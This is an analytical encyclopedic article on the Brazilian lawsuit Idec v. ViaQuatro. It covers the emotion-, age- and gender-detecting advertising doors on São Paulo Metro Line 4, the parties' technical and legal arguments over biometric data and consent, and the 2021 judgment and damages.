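# Idec v. ViaQuatro: the lawsuit over emotion-detecting advertising doors on São Paulo Metro Line 4

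## The doors, the complaint and the 2018 injunction

*Idec v. ViaQuatro* is a Brazilian lawsuit about emotion-detecting cameras in metro advertising. In 2018 ViaQuatro, the private operator of Line 4 of the São Paulo Metro, fitted some of its platform doors with advertising screens, cameras and software that estimated the age, gender and emotion of the people in front of them. Idec, the Brazilian Institute of Consumer Protection, sued that August, and a judge ordered the cameras turned off later that year. ViaQuatro lost at trial in 2021 and again in 2023, when the Court of Justice of the State of São Paulo (TJSP) raised the damages. Some English-language reports confuse the case with a later one about security cameras, which concerns the state company Metrô, not ViaQuatro.

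ViaQuatro, whose full name is Concessionária da Linha 4 do Metrô de São Paulo S.A., holds a concession, a contract that lets a private company run a public service and earn money from it. When CityLab reported on the doors in May 2018, Line 4 was the only privately run part of the network and carried 700,000 passengers every weekday, by the company's count. ViaQuatro was the only defendant, but the software came from another company, AdMobilize. According to an opinion by IRIS, a Brazilian research institute on internet and society, which Idec filed in July 2019, ViaQuatro owned the cameras and AdMobilize's artificial intelligence analysed what they filmed.

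The Public Defender's Office of the State of São Paulo joined Idec as a co-plaintiff. Instituto Alana (2019), a children's rights organisation, petitioned to support Idec's side as amicus curiae, an outside expert who advises the court, because the cameras also filmed children.

### What ViaQuatro installed

The platform doors on Line 4 stand between waiting passengers and the track. In April 2018 ViaQuatro began using some of them as advertising space under the name Digital Interactive Doors. Eduardo Ulian, a consumer prosecutor at the state prosecution service (Ministério Público do Estado de São Paulo, 2018), recorded much of what the company said about the doors at the time. His opinion of 13 September 2018 quotes two press releases and an e-mail.

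In the first release, dated 8 April, ViaQuatro's president Harald Zwetkoff called the doors a new communication and marketing tool. He said they could help create strategies for specific audiences and make messages more effective or even increase sales. The second release, from May, gave more technical detail. Each set of two platform doors had a sensor, and the screens were to carry guidance campaigns and service messages as well as advertisements. The software detected human presence from the shape of the face and interpreted some facial expressions as suggesting one of four emotions. It used height to classify people as children, young people or adults, and the shape of the face to determine gender.

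These descriptions do not quite match. The e-mail lists three emotions (anger, joy and neutrality), while the May release has four. The four that Zwetkoff listed for CityLab (happy, unsatisfied, surprised and neutral) did not include anger. ViaQuatro also wrote in the e-mail that the sensor "recognises the person" by analysing face and body shapes. The company would soon argue in court that it recognised nobody, but in the e-mail it probably meant only that the sensor could tell a person from an object.

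ViaQuatro gave a longer list of functions in its answer to the lawsuit, which Judge Patrícia Martins Conceição quoted in the trial judgment of May 2021. An English translation of the judgment is headed São Paulo Court of Appeals (2021), although a trial court issued it. According to ViaQuatro, the doors counted people and views, and measured how long people stayed and how long they paid attention. They also registered gender, age group, emotion, "vision factor", peak viewing hours and the distance at which the camera detected someone. The company insisted that all of this was "merely statistical data".

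Zwetkoff told CityLab that the project was a one-year experiment with two exclusive advertisers: LG, which supplied the screens, and Hypera Pharma, a large Brazilian pharmaceutical company. Zwetkoff also said that the doors did not identify passengers or record or store images. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *O caso das câmeras de reconhecimento facial no Metrô de São Paulo* (2022) describes the plan as one to show passengers personalised advertisements. Nothing in the statements Ulian quoted indicates that the screens changed to suit each passenger, as that description might suggest. The statements fit better with the cycle IRIS outlined, in which the operator gathers reactions, turns them into usable information and passes it to advertisers, who then make more effective advertisements for the same public.

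It is unclear how many stations had the doors. CityLab named Luz, Paulista and Pinheiros. The complaint, as Ulian and Conceição both summarised it, also listed República, Fradique Coutinho, Faria Lima and Butantã, for a total of seven. ViaQuatro may have added doors between May and August, or Idec may have been listing stations on the line rather than stations with cameras, since the Portuguese sentence allows either reading. About half of the line's passengers, some 350,000 people a day, entered through the three stations that CityLab named. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, probably took its figure of "around 350,000 passersby" from this number when it wrote about the case after the 2021 judgment.

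### Detection, recognition and emotion

Much of the case depends on what the software did with a face, and explaining that requires distinguishing three terms. For example, a woman waiting at Pinheiros might look up at an advertisement for cold medicine and smile.

*Face detection* means finding a face in the camera's image. The software can then add one to its count of viewers without establishing whose face it is.

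*Facial recognition* means matching a face to a particular person or to a stored template. Loureiro and Carneiro (2020), in *Problematizando o direito à privacidade e à proteção de dados pessoais*, distinguish two uses of biometric systems. Verification checks whether a person is who she claims to be, and identification finds out who she is. Both require stored data to compare her with.

*Emotion recognition* software measures cues such as the position of the mouth and eyebrows and assigns a label, in her case presumably "happy". It doesn't need her name or a file on her. The label fits her expression, but she may not be happy, and she may be smiling because of a message from a friend rather than the cold medicine.

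ViaQuatro maintained that its doors detected faces and classified expressions but never recognised anyone, though journalists and campaigners tended to call the whole system "facial recognition". Zwetkoff told CityLab that the doors could count *unique* viewers, which seems somewhat at odds with the company's position. To avoid counting the same person twice, the software presumably has to keep some information about them, if only for the seconds they stand there. One of the main disputes between the parties was whether such brief processing amounts to using personal data.

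### The law in August 2018

When the doors appeared, Brazil had no general law on personal data. Rafael Zanatta, then a digital rights coordinator at Idec, told CityLab that Brazilian law protected people's data only while they were using an internet application. If a company collected someone's information on a metro platform, Zanatta said, "There is no applicable legislation."

Idec prepared a case under consumer law. The Consumer Defence Code of 1990 guarantees clear information about products and services and bans abusive commercial practices. Zanatta argued that people who depend on Line 4 to get to work cannot realistically refuse the camera, so the company was coercing them into giving up information about themselves. Using consumer law also meant that Idec did not have to prove ViaQuatro knew anyone's name, because a company can fail to inform its customers about a survey even if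 the survey is anonymous.

The General Data Protection Law (LGPD), Law 13,709, passed on 14 August 2018, two weeks before Idec filed. It sets stricter conditions for companies' use of sensitive personal data. Zanatta had warned in May that businesses were lobbying to keep biometric information out of that category, but the LGPD lists it as sensitive. It does so only "when connected to a natural person", and both sides later argued over those words.

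Idec could not yet rely much on the new law. As Instituto Alana noted in its petition, the LGPD was due to apply only after 18 months. That delay was later extended, and the law took effect in September 2020. Idec still cited it in the complaint, alongside the Consumer Defence Code, a 2017 statute on the rights of public service users, the constitutional right to one's image and the rules that protect children.

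### The complaint

Idec filed a public civil action in the 37th Civil Court of São Paulo on 30 August 2018. Associations and public bodies may bring this type of collective lawsuit to protect group or public interests. Idec (2023) describes it to foreign readers as similar to a class action. Idec sued in its own name and did not have to find a passenger whose face the cameras had captured. Any collective damages would go to the Fund for the Defence of Diffuse Rights (FDD), a public fund. An association that loses such a case does not pay the other side's costs unless it acted in bad faith, which reduces the financial risk of suing a metro operator.

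Instituto Alana's petition sets out what Idec wanted. ViaQuatro was to:

- stop using the sensors immediately, with a fine of R$50,000 for each day of disobedience;
- use no biometric data, or any other means of identifying passengers, without proof of their consent;
- create a tool that would tell passengers how the doors used their biometric data and let them opt in expressly;
- compensate passengers for the improper use of their image;
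- pay at least R$100 million in collective damages to the FDD.

Only the first of these was urgent. Brazilian courts can grant urgent relief at the start of a case if the claimant's right looks probable and delay would cause harm, and Idec asked for the cameras to be switched off while the rest of the case continued.

### The injunction

The Ministério Público do Estado de São Paulo supported the request for urgent relief. Ulian had no technical inspection to rely on and did not need one, because ViaQuatro's own publicity showed that the doors collected and processed images of passengers. Ulian found no sign in any release, news report or reply from the company that it gave passengers adequate notice or asked for their consent. Ulian also thought that the camera's position in the advertising panel disguised it, because people looked at the advertisement and did not notice the camera filming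 them.

There was less evidence about what happened to the data afterwards. Ulian raised discrimination, fraud and transfers to other companies as risks but did not find that they had occurred. In the opinion, Ulian argued that because ViaQuatro had published very little despite running a public service, the court should shift the burden of proof from Idec to the company, as the Consumer Defence Code permits. Ulian recommended that ViaQuatro stop capturing data until it could prove that it informed passengers beforehand and had the express consent of each person the cameras might film.

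The judge granted the injunction after receiving this opinion, so no earlier than 13 September 2018, and before ViaQuatro had filed its defence. According to the 2021 judgment, the order required the company to stop collecting images, sounds and any other data through the doors, and to switch off the installed cameras within 48 hours. The penalty was the R$50,000 a day that Idec had asked for. The inclusion of sounds is surprising, since none of ViaQuatro's quoted descriptions mentions a microphone. The judge seems to have preferred a broad order to an argument about exactly what the sensor detected. Conceição's summary of the order contains no equivalent of Ulian's "until", the condition under which the company could have turned the cameras back on.

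Loureiro and Carneiro give the most useful account of the reasons for the injunction. They cite the page of the decision itself, although they wrongly place the cameras on the train doors. By their account, the judge relied on the protection of intimacy and private life, and found that the purpose of collecting and processing the data was not clear enough, especially for a public service. Those reasons did not depend on the LGPD, which was not yet in force, or on proof that the software could identify anyone.

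### Stickers and screens

In the order, the judge overlooked a further urgent request that Idec had added to its complaint after Ulian's opinion entered the case file. Idec asked for a clarification, and the judge then ordered ViaQuatro to put stickers over the cameras as well. The stickers were meant to ensure that the company obeyed. Passengers could see them, but could not easily tell whether a camera was off.

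The amendment also changed the final ruling Idec asked for. ViaQuatro later argued that the complaint was defective because its requests contradicted one another, and Idec replied that the amendment had removed any contradiction. The court sided with Idec. Conceição did not say what the contradiction had been, but the judgment states Idec's main demand in two ways, first as a flat ban on using biometric data and later as a ban on using it without consent. The contradiction was probably between the flat ban and Idec's request for an opt-in tool, which would make little sense under such a ban.

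ViaQuatro told the court that it had complied. It seems to have turned off the advertising screens along with the cameras, because it later asked twice for permission to use the screens again, arguing that they worked independently of AdMobilize's system. It then announced that it would switch them back on anyway. In a decision after Idec filed the IRIS opinion in July 2019, the court explained that ViaQuatro had never needed permission. The injunction prohibited it from using the cameras to collect information about passengers but did not restrict advertising, so it could sell space on the doors as long as the cameras were covered.

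## What Idec and ViaQuatro each argued

With the cameras off and covered, the parties argued about whether ViaQuatro had done anything wrong. They agreed on much of what the doors did, but ViaQuatro called it a demographic survey that singled nobody out, while Idec called it market research that passengers could not refuse.

### ViaQuatro's defence

ViaQuatro argued that the doors detected faces but did not recognise them. In its answer to the lawsuit, which Judge Conceição quoted in the São Paulo Court of Appeals document, it described the facial features that the doors picked up as "fully unconnected to the identity of a person". ViaQuatro said it learned about its public as a whole, such as how many women looked at an advertisement, and did not build a consumption profile of any individual.

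The company also said that it kept no information about individuals. As IRIS summarised the defence, the system erased this information as soon as it had added it to the totals. The totals were anonymous, and data protection rules cover only information about identified or identifiable people. AdMobilize went further in an FAQ excerpted in Access Now's *Brazil Expert Opinion Facial Categorization*. It called its product "anonymous by design" and wrote that it never collected private information. Idec's allies emphasised the difference between these claims, because a company can't erase information it never collected.

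ViaQuatro added that all of its estimates were of "low precision", which it said confirmed that they could not identify anyone. This argument has some merit, since a record that somebody, probably male and probably adult, looked at a screen for three seconds is of little use for finding him. But it was odd for ViaQuatro to call its audience figures imprecise when it had promoted them to advertisers.

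Finally, ViaQuatro argued that the concession allowed it to earn money from advertising and that the state authority had approved the doors. It seems to have also argued that this income helps keep fares down, because the prosecutors denied it. IRIS accepted that clause 10.1.1 of the concession contract permits commercial use of the space. It also anticipated the best version of ViaQuatro's argument, which is that metro operators have long rented out advertising panels, and passengers don't choose whether to see those either.

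### What IBP examined

To show that the system worked as described, ViaQuatro filed a technical opinion that it had commissioned from the Instituto Brasileiro de Peritos (IBP), a Brazilian institute of forensic experts. IBP examined four things:

- a diagram of the data flow;
- the guide to the dashboard on which ViaQuatro read its results;
- a package of finished results that the software had e-mailed to ViaQuatro;
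- a promotional video by AdMobilize.

IBP reported no evidence that the system handled personal data, and concluded that the software "has no memory".

IBP based part of its reasoning on the video, in which a coloured square surrounds each face and changes colour when the software detects the same person again. IBP inferred that the software was registering the person as new and so had kept nothing about them. If that were right, it would help ViaQuatro a great deal, because the software would not be recognising anyone. It would also be hard to reconcile with Zwetkoff's remark that the doors could count unique viewers, unless "unique" covered only one uninterrupted stay in front of the screen.

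Idec replied that IBP's method could not establish the facts in dispute and that IBP should have reverse-engineered the software. It asked for 60 days to file its own opinion, which came from IRIS. On the coloured square, IRIS pointed out that Google Docs can give a user a new colour each time she opens a file, even though the system has identified her.

The more general criticism was that IBP had examined only AdMobilize's descriptions and the finished product. The diagram and the video were no better evidence than a statement by the company. The dashboard and the e-mailed results were better evidence, but they showed only what ViaQuatro received, and AdMobilize might have kept more. IBP did not report seeing the raw images or the data that the internet-connected cameras sent onwards. IRIS wanted someone to monitor that traffic and inspect the databases and servers. It also argued that trade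 secrecy was no obstacle, because an expert can reverse-engineer a program without the source code by watching the instructions it sends to the processor. ViaQuatro had also filed a notary's record, but it described only the software's interface.

IRIS argued that IBP had not shown how it reached its conclusions, but did not claim they were false. ViaQuatro also had not filed its contract with AdMobilize, which might have included a promise not to re-identify anyone. AdMobilize had a reason to keep the data, since models of faces labeled with emotions are useful for training and testing software. This motive does not prove that AdMobilize kept the data, but IRIS thought it was enough for a reasonable doubt.

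A case from Norway illustrates the doubt. In 2017 a digital advertisement outside a pizzeria in Oslo crashed, and a passer-by saw that its software was listing his gender and approximate age, whether he wore glasses, how long he had paid attention and how he reacted. The restaurant removed the sensor and said it had only been a test. While the advertisement was working, nobody looking at it could have known about the list. Similarly, nobody could tell from ViaQuatro's dashboard what AdMobilize's servers held.

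### Research without notice or choice

In its complaint, as quoted by Instituto Alana, Idec described the doors as a kind of automated market research done without the participant's authorisation, and said that ViaQuatro could make money by selling the data. Lucas Sammachi Fracca, a lawyer for Idec, later called it "forced market research". Most of Idec's case did not depend on whether AdMobilize kept the images. ViaQuatro had put up no notices to tell passengers about the research, and those who found out could reliably avoid it only by not using Line 4.

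IRIS argued that a notice would not have been enough, since telling people that a company is violating their rights does not end the violation. It relied partly on the 2017 statute on public service users, which requires providers to use means that suit the purpose of the service. Counting passengers might help ViaQuatro plan timetables and train numbers, but detecting their gender and their reactions to an advertisement would not. IRIS also compared the arrangement to tied selling, where a shop makes customers buy one product to get another. Passengers had to give up data as well as pay the fare, without knowing the full extent of what they were giving up.

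In its final opinion, which Conceição quoted at length in the São Paulo Court of Appeals document, the Ministério Público considered the compulsory nature of the survey the gravest abuse. The prosecutors argued that permission under the concession to sell advertising space did not include permission to conduct research on the people in front of it. They said the state's approval made no difference, because the state cannot give away citizens' fundamental rights. They also did not accept that the doors helped to keep fares moderate, since they said the profit went to ViaQuatro alone.

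IRIS explained the distinction between space and research in terms of ownership. An operator controls the panels it rents out, but the reactions it sells come from its passengers. The distinction is less clear than this suggests, because an advertiser who rents a panel in a busy station is really paying for the passengers' attention, which ViaQuatro doesn't own either.

Perhaps a better distinction is that a passenger can ignore a poster. According to AdMobilize's documentation, as Access Now quotes it, the software counted every face that passed as an "impression". An impression became a "view" if the person faced within five degrees of the sensor for more than half a second, and the software estimated age, gender and emotion from the views. A passenger could therefore have avoided the emotion reading by looking away from the screen, but only if she had known about it.

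The public defenders argued that passengers lacked even the minimum information they would have needed to protest against the emotion detection, because ViaQuatro had not publicised it. They described the result as the "systematic commercialization of users". They did not object to advertising on the platforms. ViaQuatro opposed their joining the case.

### Children

Instituto Alana argued that if a company may not aim advertising at children, it may not use their reactions to improve its advertising either. The Consumer Defence Code treats advertising that exploits a child's inexperience as abusive. Children take the metro to school, and ViaQuatro had promised advertisers in its publicity that the software could tell children from adults. Alana's argument stretches the Code somewhat, because the advertisements on the doors may have been meant only for adults.

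Alana had a stronger argument under the LGPD, although the law was not yet in force. Article 14 requires companies to handle children's data in the children's best interest and, for those under 12, with a parent's specific consent. Alana argued that the best-interest rule took priority, so a parent could not validly consent to research that served only advertisers.

Alana went further than Idec by asking the court to bar ViaQuatro altogether from analysing the faces of children under 12. Idec wanted a tool that would let passengers opt in, but in Alana's view no such tool could work for children that young. ViaQuatro would have found such a ban hard to obey without turning the cameras off for everyone, because the software has to analyse a passenger's face before it can classify her as a child.

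Alana also warned that detection could turn into recognition. Amazon's documentation for a similar product describes how customers can store data about the faces it detects and later search for a particular person. São Paulo's fare cards were beginning to carry photographs, and the school travel card already required one, so a set of named faces for comparison could soon be available. Alana had no evidence that ViaQuatro planned to identify passengers this way. The warning is a stronger reason to prohibit the cameras than to award damages for their past use.

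ViaQuatro accepted Alana's participation on the condition that Alana address only the interests of children and adolescents. On the substance of the case, ViaQuatro repeated that the survey prioritized people's anonymity.

### Milliseconds of personal data

ViaQuatro's most serious argument was that no identifiable data remained after the process. Teofilo, Kurtz and colleagues (2019) answer this in *Public Civil Action IDEC vs. ViaQuatro*, the English version of the IRIS opinion, by dividing the process into three phases. The camera films a face, the software builds a mathematical model of it, and the system adds the results to the totals.

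Suppose again that a woman at Pinheiros looks up at the cold medicine ad and smiles, and the camera takes a picture of her. Teofilo and colleagues argue that a picture of a face is personal data by its nature, pointing out that states put photographs on identity documents. Data protection laws in Brazil and Europe set no minimum duration for processing, so it makes no difference if the picture exists for only a few milliseconds.

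The software then locates about 80 points on her face, converts them into binary numbers and infers that she is happy. Teofilo and colleagues classify this model as sensitive personal data and compare it to a fingerprint, which also consists of measurements a person can hardly change.

Her smile then becomes one more in the total. The data could become anonymous only at this point, and only if AdMobilize kept neither the picture nor the model. IRIS took this from the Article 29 Working Party, formerly the European Union's advisory body on data protection, which treated anonymisation as something a company does to personal data it already holds. On this view, by claiming to have anonymised the data, ViaQuatro admitted that it had personal data to begin with. IRIS compared this to the rule that illegally obtained evidence taints whatever investigators find through it. If ViaQuatro had no right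 to film the woman, deleting the film afterwards could not make the total lawful.

The argument about filming is hard to rebut, because a colleague of the woman would recognise her at once from the picture, and the legal test is whether someone could identify her, even if nobody tried. ViaQuatro's best reply would be that nobody could have accessed the picture while it existed. The LGPD gives this reply some support, because it defines anonymised data by the technical means reasonably available at the time of processing. But ViaQuatro would have to show that nobody, including AdMobilize, could have accessed the picture, and IBP had not examined that.

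IRIS is less convincing about the model. Eighty points may be enough to tell a smile from a frown but not one woman from another. Access Now explains that a more detailed model is more useful for analysis but also makes it easier to reconstruct the original face. Neither ViaQuatro nor AdMobilize disclosed how detailed theirs was. IRIS therefore had little basis for calling the model "clearly" sensitive, though the companies had the missing information.

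ViaQuatro's experts contradicted each other on whether the system stored anything. In a second opinion, IBP wrote that the system did not collect or record biometric data "even temporarily". In the same opinion, it agreed with the expert in another lawsuit over the doors, who wrote that the program discarded the facial points once it had finished its calculations. Access Now pointed out that the program must have held them until then.

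IRIS accepted that deleting the data still affects how much harm ViaQuatro did. It thought courts should consider proper anonymisation when they respond to an unlawful practice. Otherwise, companies might treat lawsuits as a running cost and refuse to show what they do with people's data.

The IRIS opinion derived the need for consent from the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 internet law. That step is open to question, because Zanatta had said that no existing data law covered a metro platform. Idec had less need of this argument because it could rely on consumer law.

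### Reading emotion and gender from a face

On 23 June 2020, Access Now filed an opinion that addressed a question IRIS had not raised, whether the software could really tell what passengers felt. Access Now argued that the emotion readings had no scientific basis and that the gender readings harmed trans and non-binary people, according to *Data for sale in Brazil* (2020), its press statement of the following day.

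Access Now's opinion also disputed ViaQuatro's wording. Sorting faces by age, gender and emotion goes beyond detection, and Access Now called it "facial categorisation", which some European bodies treat as a kind of facial recognition. In that broad sense, the doors used facial recognition. Access Now argued that they gathered enough information to identify people and could easily be adapted to do so, but it did not show that they had ever matched a face to a person.

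On emotion, Access Now relied on *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review of the research by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues. They tested the common view that one can readily infer a person's emotion from facial movements, and found that the evidence did not support it. People do not reliably show the same emotion with the same movements, and the same movement can accompany different emotions. An angry person may scowl, for example, but people also scowl for other reasons. Researchers had also not documented the effects of culture and context well enough to generalise. Faces may still reveal something about emotion, and a rival approach tries to do better by adding data about a person's body and surroundings. Software has improved since 2019, but measuring facial movements more accurately does not help much if the weak step is inferring emotion from them.

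AdMobilize's software had seven labels (angry, happy, calm, sad, neutral, surprised and disgusted), and the company claimed 80% accuracy. Access Now replied that inferring emotions from facial expressions was invalid regardless of the accuracy claimed, and contrasted the 80% figure with ViaQuatro's admission of low precision. It added that the technology came from Western countries, so its assumptions about expressions might not suit a population as mixed as Brazil's.

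ViaQuatro could fairly have answered that advertisers don't need every label to be right. If one advertisement draws twice as many smiles as another, that comparison is useful to them even if some of the people smiling are unhappy. But that would mean the doors measured smiles, while ViaQuatro had told the public that they detected emotions. Access Now considered this a deception of the advertisers as well as an intrusion on the passengers. Passengers had not given permission for anyone to guess their feelings, whether or not the guesses were right, and in Access Now's view the inaccuracy also left the company without a valid purpose for collecting the data.

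The software classified every passenger as male or female, with a claimed accuracy of 80–90%. Access Now drew on *The Misgendering Machines* (2018) by Os Keyes, a researcher in human-computer interaction, who found that such systems treat gender as something a machine can determine from a person's body. They are especially likely to misclassify trans people, and they can never classify non-binary people correctly because they have no category for them. Keyes concluded that better data would not solve this, since the system would still assign people a gender without asking them. Access Now considered the practice especially inappropriate in a public service in Brazil, where one annual count recorded 124 killings of trans people in 2019, more of them in São Paulo than in any other state.

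ViaQuatro's public statements do not support Access Now's assumption that the doors chose advertisements according to what they inferred about each passenger. Keyes's example of a trans man who watches a billboard switch to dresses as he approaches therefore fits the doors poorly. A trans passenger on Line 4 would probably never have learned how the software had classified him. The remaining objection is that a public transport company recorded a gender for him that might be wrong, and that he could not find out or correct it.

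## How the courts decided the disputed points

Judge Patrícia Martins Conceição of the 37th Civil Court decided the case on 7 May 2021. In the State of São Paulo Court of Appeals' *Judgment* (2021), she barred ViaQuatro from collecting passengers' images without their consent and ordered it to pay R$100,000, a thousandth of what Idec had asked for. She avoided some of the disputed questions. For example, she did not compare the technical opinions of IBP and IRIS or consider whether the software could really read emotions.

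### Who had to prove what

ViaQuatro argued that the doors produced only statistics, stored no images and identified nobody. Conceição held that ViaQuatro had to prove this and had failed to. She relied on article 373, II of the Civil Procedure Code, which requires a defendant to prove any fact that would defeat the claimant's right. She added that ViaQuatro ran a public service, and that nobody disputed that it had installed equipment that recorded passengers for advertising and statistics. She therefore expected full proof that the system stored no personal data and recognised no faces, and an account of what happened to the recorded material.

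This reasoning is open to objection. The same article requires a claimant to prove the facts its claim depends on, so ViaQuatro could argue that Idec, having alleged storage, had to prove it. ViaQuatro had also in fact disputed that the equipment recorded anyone. Shifting the burden of proof under the Consumer Defence Code, as Idec had repeatedly asked the court to do, seems a more natural route. But if Conceição had waited until the final judgment to shift it, ViaQuatro could have complained that it had no chance to respond with more evidence.

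At the evidence stage, ViaQuatro said its documents were enough and praised the "notorious technical excellence" of IBP's opinion. The prosecutors then proposed an examination by a court-appointed expert in case the court refused Idec time to file its own opinion. ViaQuatro opposed this. Conceição considered an examination of the equipment and its systems essential to the company's case, and she held ViaQuatro's failure to request one against it.

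Idec did not want an examination either, once it could file the IRIS opinion. One of the precedents Conceição cited confirms that a judge may order evidence on her own initiative, but she did not do so. As a result, no court-appointed expert examined the doors or AdMobilize's servers, and Conceição made no finding that anyone had stored a passenger's face or matched it to a name.

The judge wrote that even if ViaQuatro had disproved facial recognition, it had undoubtedly captured passengers' images without their knowledge or consent, for its own commercial benefit and that of the company it hired. ViaQuatro had admitted that the doors detected faces and registered gender, age group and emotion. Idec would therefore probably have won on this point even if it had carried the burden of proof.

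### The report from the dismissed suit

ViaQuatro's most useful evidence came from a separate lawsuit that three people had brought against the company over the doors. The expert in that case had reported that the program discarded the facial points after its calculations, and the court dismissed the suit. ViaQuatro filed the report and the dismissal with Conceição and asked her to admit the report as "borrowed evidence", which is evidence from one case used in another.

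Brazilian law allows evidence from another suit only if the other side has had a fair chance to contest it. Conceição explained that the party the evidence would harm must either have taken part in producing it or agree to its use. Idec, the public defenders, the prosecutors and Instituto Alana had taken no part in the earlier suit, so they could not question the expert or appoint technical assistants of their own. They objected to the report, and Conceição excluded it.

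The prosecutors argued more bluntly that ViaQuatro's opponents in the earlier suit had faced the company alone, with less information, expertise and money. They found it suspicious that the company now wanted to submit a finished report after giving up its chance to obtain one under their scrutiny.

The exclusion seems right. Idec would have had good questions for the expert, starting with what the cameras sent to AdMobilize and what AdMobilize kept.

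Conceição added that the report would not have helped ViaQuatro anyway, because the expert had tested identical equipment with the same configuration, not the installed doors. This reason is weaker, since the same program on the same hardware should treat a face in the same way, and the injunction may have ruled out a live test on the platforms. But a test on a copy could not show what data the installed cameras had sent out in 2018, or what had happened to that data since.

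Two lawsuits over the same doors had opposite results. Conceição did not discuss the other court's reasons. The prosecutors believed the outcome would have been very different if they had been present.

### Detection as biometric data

The LGPD treats biometric data as sensitive "when connected to a natural person", and ViaQuatro argued that its data were not connected to any person. Conceição quoted the phrase without interpreting it, then turned to Decree 10,046 of 2019, which concerns data sharing within the federal administration. The decree defines biometric attributes as measurable features "which might be collected for automated recognition purposes" and lists the shape of the face as one of them.

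From this she concluded that even mere detection, where nobody can identify the individual, "seems to already touch the concept of biometric data". This wording is tentative for such an important step. The Portuguese original, the Tribunal de Justiça do Estado de São Paulo's *Sentença*, uses the verb *esbarrar*, "to bump into".

The decree partly supports Conceição. Its definition depends on what a feature could be used for, so the shape of a face qualifies even if nobody uses it to recognise anyone. But a decree cannot remove a condition that Congress wrote into a statute, and Conceição did not explain how the condition was met. Narrower definitions are also common. A Heinrich Böll Foundation glossary (2024), which is not law, defines biometric data as data from a physical trait that identify a person individually. It gives the face as an example, but a tally of smiles at Pinheiros would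 not fit the definition.

The case file already contained a better argument from IRIS, that the picture of a face is personal data while it exists. Such a picture is connected, however briefly, to the person in it in an ordinary sense. Conceição came close to this argument when she referred to detection with access to a person's image and face. But she did not separate the picture from the data the software derived from it, or ask whether anyone could have accessed the picture before the software deleted it.

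The classification matters because it affects whether a company needs consent. The LGPD lets companies use ordinary personal data on several grounds, including their own legitimate interest, provided that people's rights do not outweigh it. Companies cannot use sensitive data on that ground. They need clear and specific consent or one of a short list of exceptions, and Conceição saw no exception that applied. (The English translation has "i.e." where the Portuguese has "or", which makes the exceptions look like a form of consent.) If she had treated the images as ordinary personal data, ViaQuatro could have argued that audience measurement was a legitimate interest and did not require consent.

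By the end of the judgment, the judge no longer hedges and lists the rules on "the sensitive personal data collected" among those that ViaQuatro violated.

### Past filming and future filming

ViaQuatro's cameras ran before the LGPD took effect, so Conceição separated the orders Idec wanted from the damages. She reasoned that an order not to film applies from the judgment onwards, so the law in force at that point governs it. The same applied to any future processing of data that ViaQuatro had already captured. This does not make the LGPD retroactive, since a company has no right to keep filming in 2021 under the 2018 rules.

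Her summary of ViaQuatro's violations blurs the distinction, because the conduct had ended before the LGPD applied. But the damages concern only past conduct, and for those she relied on consumer law, the statute on public civil actions and the right to one's image.

The findings under consumer law are the firmest in the judgment, and a higher court could uphold them even if it rejected everything Conceição wrote about biometric data. Nobody disputed that ViaQuatro had told passengers nothing about the use of their images, before or afterwards. Conceição held that this violated their right to clear information and their protection against coercive or unfair commercial methods, both under article 6 of the Consumer Defence Code. She also endorsed the prosecutors' objection to the compulsory survey.

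Image rights also apply without the LGPD. Article 20 of the Civil Code lets people prohibit the unauthorised use of their image for commercial purposes, and "use" is broad enough to cover a camera that reads faces for advertisers. Conceição also cited Precedent 403 of the Superior Court of Justice (STJ), Brazil's highest court for most questions of federal law. The precedent entitles people to compensation without proof of loss when someone *publishes* their image for profit without permission. It fits this case poorly because there was no evidence that ViaQuatro had published any images.

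Conceição noted that ViaQuatro had given only generic answers to Instituto Alana's arguments about children. She cited the constitutional priority of children's rights, the protection of their image and the LGPD's best-interest rule. But she did not adopt the complete ban Alana wanted on analysing the faces of children under 12.

### Consent, and the exception for security

The final order forbids ViaQuatro from capturing images, sounds or any other personal data of passengers through the equipment on Line 4 without their prior consent. To resume the practice, the company must first tell passengers clearly and specifically how it collects and uses their data, and adopt suitable tools for obtaining consent. Conceição confirmed the 2018 injunction and set no new penalty, so the existing penalty of R$50,000 a day presumably still applied.

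ViaQuatro could therefore bring back the doors, including emotion recognition, if passengers agreed. That would be difficult in practice, because a camera that is always on films passengers before the software can check whether they have consented. ViaQuatro would need something like a button that starts the camera, or a marked area that passengers can easily avoid. Either would probably give advertisers a smaller and less natural sample than the original doors. Conceição did not specify which tools would be adequate, or who would consent for a child travelling alone.

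The order binds only ViaQuatro on Line 4, and Conceição distinguished the doors, which filmed passengers for advertisers, from security cameras. She wrote that filming passengers to protect them or keep order would "not only be acceptable, but necessary", because the operator of a public service has to look after the people on its premises. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *IDEC vs. Via Quatro* (2022) is therefore too broad in summarising the ruling as requiring consent for any facial recognition or detection software.

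Her distinction depends on the purpose of the filming. This is sensible, since passengers benefit from security cameras and mostly expect them, but it is hard to reconcile with her view of biometric data. If a camera handles sensitive data whenever it has access to a face, an ordinary security camera does so too, and its operator would need one of the LGPD's exceptions to the consent requirement. The exception for protecting life or physical safety might apply.

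She also did not distinguish between cameras that guards watch and cameras that match faces against a list of suspects. Face-matching cameras do much more with a face than ViaQuatro said its doors did. The case did not involve a security system, so her remark did not settle whether a metro operator may use one with facial recognition.

### From R$100 million to R$100,000

Idec had asked for both compensation for the passengers and collective damages of at least R$100 million. Conceição refused to award the two separately. She thought the claim on behalf of everyone who had used the stations duplicated the collective one. Idec had offered no figures for passengers' individual losses and no way to calculate them, even though it had written in its complaint that proof would not be very difficult. It had also not shown how much ViaQuatro earned from the images.

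Collective moral damages compensate for an injury to a community's shared values. Conceição cited a 2009 STJ decision which held that such damages require no proof of pain or distress. In that case, a bus company had made elderly people register for free travel, although the law required them only to show an identity document.

A violation of the law justifies collective damages only if it is significant and goes beyond what society can tolerate. In a 2020 decision that Conceição also cited, the TJSP refused collective damages over the misuse of a parking space for disabled people. Conceição found ViaQuatro's conduct serious enough because it had used the images of an "incalculable" number of people, including children, for commercial purposes and without telling them.

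Idec calculated the amount by multiplying the average number of passengers on Line 4 by the ticket price, taking into account ViaQuatro's gross revenue in the period, and then applying a percentage, which gave R$100 million. The starting figures seemed reasonable to Conceição, mainly because ViaQuatro had not contested them, but she rejected the percentage and the total as excessive. There was no proof that anyone had shared, permanently stored or published the images, and she worried that such a large award might harm the service or raise fares.

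The point about storage seems inconsistent with her earlier reasoning. She found ViaQuatro liable partly because it had not proved that it stored nothing, but set lower damages because nobody had proved that it stored something. A court may reasonably require stronger evidence to punish a company than to restrain it. But this gives a defendant a reason to avoid an expert examination, since finding stored faces could lead to much higher damages.

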